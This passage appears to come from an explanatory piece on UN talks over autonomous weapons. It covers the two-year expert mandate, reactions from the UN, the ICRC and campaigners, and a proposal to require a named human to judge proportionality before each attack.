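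The conference agreed on less than either proposal. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that a group of governmental experts will have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and repeated its call to ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed Russia, the United States and other major powers for resisting stronger language.

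The decision creates no new restrictions, so existing law and national policy will still govern casualty limits while the experts work. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. This makes it hard for a commander to judge a particular attack, unless the mission is short and covers a small area.

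The experts could address this without agreeing on any number of deaths, by requiring that a named person judge proportionality for the target, or for a narrowly defined type of target, within a stated period before each attack. France's proposal for parameters limited in time is a step toward such a rule, and Human Rights Watch would presumably want the period to be very short. Russia's wish to let each state choose its own forms of control would be a serious obstacle, because the group has worked by consensus.
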